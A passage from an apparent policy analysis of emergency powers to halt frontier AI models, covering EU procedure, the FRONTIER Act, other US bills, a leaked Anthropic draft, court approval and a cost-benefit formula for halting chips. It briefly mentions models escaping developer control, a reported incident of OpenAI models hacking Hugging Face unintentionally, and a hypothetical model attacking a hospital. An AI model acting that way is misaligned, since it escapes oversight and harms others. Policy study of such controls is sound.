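The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it requires a measure. If the matter is too urgent to wait, it can act first but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It must send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court does not suspend a decision unless the judges order a suspension.

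These powers mostly concern models on the market. The Commission probably could not use them to order a halt to a training run that has just begun, and it cannot use them to disable anyone's chips.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The pending American bills apply to models and their developers instead of chips, but an order to stop training a model also leaves the chips that were training it idle.

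The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out an emergency procedure for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve specified conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

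The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, but the department would have to disclose all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

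A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. The developer could ask a federal court in Washington to examine the facts only after the final order was issued. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that leaves the Secretary considerable room for judgement.

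A developer could therefore lose six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real. That is much longer than the five days in the mining case, and longer than some of the large training runs in the earlier timing examples. Under the bill, if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court could review it only on a constitutional claim. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but a company might lose its lead from a single unreviewed halt.

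The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the money, which should satisfy *Jarkesy*. But the defendant could not use that suit to argue that a final order was invalid, so the protection in *McLaughlin* would probably not help. An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue, which could include the cloud provider that supplied the chips.

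The text sets some limits on these orders. Each order must state what would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, licensed private verifiers would have 72 hours after finding such a risk to refer it to the Secretary. This would give the Secretary an outside opinion, though the Secretary could also act without one.

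### Later bills and Anthropic's draft

Representative Lori Trahan, who co-led the original bill with Jay Obernolte, has since released a revised version without him as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

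| Proposal | Who decides first | What justifies stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised text | The government, through a Commerce Department regulator | The model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a licensing system | The developer lacks approval to release it |
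| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk |

Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a company would have to wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas an emergency-order system lets it go ahead until officials stop it. A slow regulator could therefore hold up a release without ordering a halt. For companies, a deadline for decisions might then matter as much as a right of appeal.

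The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside companies before the companies used or released them. Hashim and colleagues report that the Act could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt models would begin almost immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would provide due process and limit the emergency power to "a serious and immediate danger", but the outline does not describe an appeal. A company can generally challenge an agency's final decision in federal court unless a statute restricts review, as export-control law does.

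Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

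Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating a draft, a version of which leaked in October 2026. Under that version, the government could block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is prior authorization in the strict sense, which none of the Commerce Department's proposed emergency powers appears to include. A similar idea had appeared in an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation, under which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that supports that draft.

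### Should a court have to agree first?

Supporters of a court requirement can argue that the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the President's pleasure, might use an emergency order to punish a company that had criticised the administration or to help a rival. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not shield a regulator from presidential pressure, but federal judges are still protected. Their approval is also most useful before a shutdown, because American law rarely compensates a company for an official's honest mistake.

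A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Merger law requires companies to report a large deal and then wait, usually for 30 days, so that officials have time to decide whether to ask a court to block the deal. An AI law could similarly require notice before a large training run or a release.

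Critics have good reasons to worry about proof as well as speed. The government would have to show that a new system was about to cause a catastrophe, although the system had harmed nobody yet and its developer held most of the evidence. A cautious judge might wait for clearer signs. By then, someone might have released or stolen the model's weights, and no court can recall every copy, so wrongly delaying a shutdown can be as permanent a mistake as wrongly ordering one. Judges also lack the technical staff that a regulator could hire, and the Carter Page case showed how much they may miss when they hear only one side.

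Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a harsher criticism, that the draft is autocratic and lets technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". The objection is to the threshold for action, not to the court. The original FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk and specifies a number of deaths and injuries, but it leaves the decision to the Secretary.

Congress could change the standard of proof while still requiring a judge's approval. For example, a judge might approve a two-week halt if officials had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger, and demand stronger proof before extending it. That would answer much of the criticism about evidence. It would not help if a model was already attacking a hospital's computers and no judge was available, so the law would still need an exception for the first day or two, like the one for urgent British surveillance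 warrants. With that exception, the arguments for requiring court approval seem stronger than those against it.

### When to hold the hearing

A later appeal is enough for a private warning. The agency can withdraw a mistaken warning with little harm done, and requiring a hearing before each one would discourage officials from using their mildest measure. A public warning can drive away customers, so the company should at least have a few days to correct the facts before publication.

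A fine should wait for a hearing, since the delay usually does the government little harm. If the company might hide its money or dissolve itself first, a court could freeze some of its assets while the hearing goes ahead.

The existing sequence of written notice, reply and decision suits licence denials because the chips stay where they are in the meantime. Applicants should then have a quick appeal to an independent body, since their customers will not wait long. A company should get a hearing before losing a licence it already relies on, unless shipments are about to reach a forbidden buyer.

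An order to halt a training run is the best candidate for a short order followed by a prompt hearing. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, w the chance that a real danger causes harm during the wait for a hearing, D the damage and C the cost of a mistaken order. If an immediate order would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p·w·D > (1 − p)·C.

This example assumes $1 billion in damage, a one-in-ten chance that a real danger strikes in the week before a hearing, and the 25,000 chips from the earlier example. At $2 per chip per hour, halting them for the week's 168 hours costs $8.4 million. Halting them before the hearing is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above about 8%. If the agency instead destroyed the chips by remote command, and each was worth $40,000, a mistake would cost $1 billion and the chance would have to exceed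 91%. All these inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the company's lost lead and any harm to other customers.

The first result supports a short halt, but that support weakens as the halt gets longer. A hearing within a week would catch many mistakes while the losses were still modest. At the hearing, the agency should have to prove its case to someone outside the department, and the order should end automatically if the hearing does not take place on time. A later appeal alone would be inadequate, because competitors might overtake the company before it won.

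Officials should permanently disable chips only after a full hearing and any appeal. A temporary lock protects the public just as well while the case continues, so an emergency never justifies permanently disabling the chips sooner. Even a temporary lock should normally require a judge's approval and evidence that the owner has ignored an order to stop or cannot carry it out. Officials should also have to identify who else uses the chips and, if the hardware allows it, lock only the chips running the suspect work.
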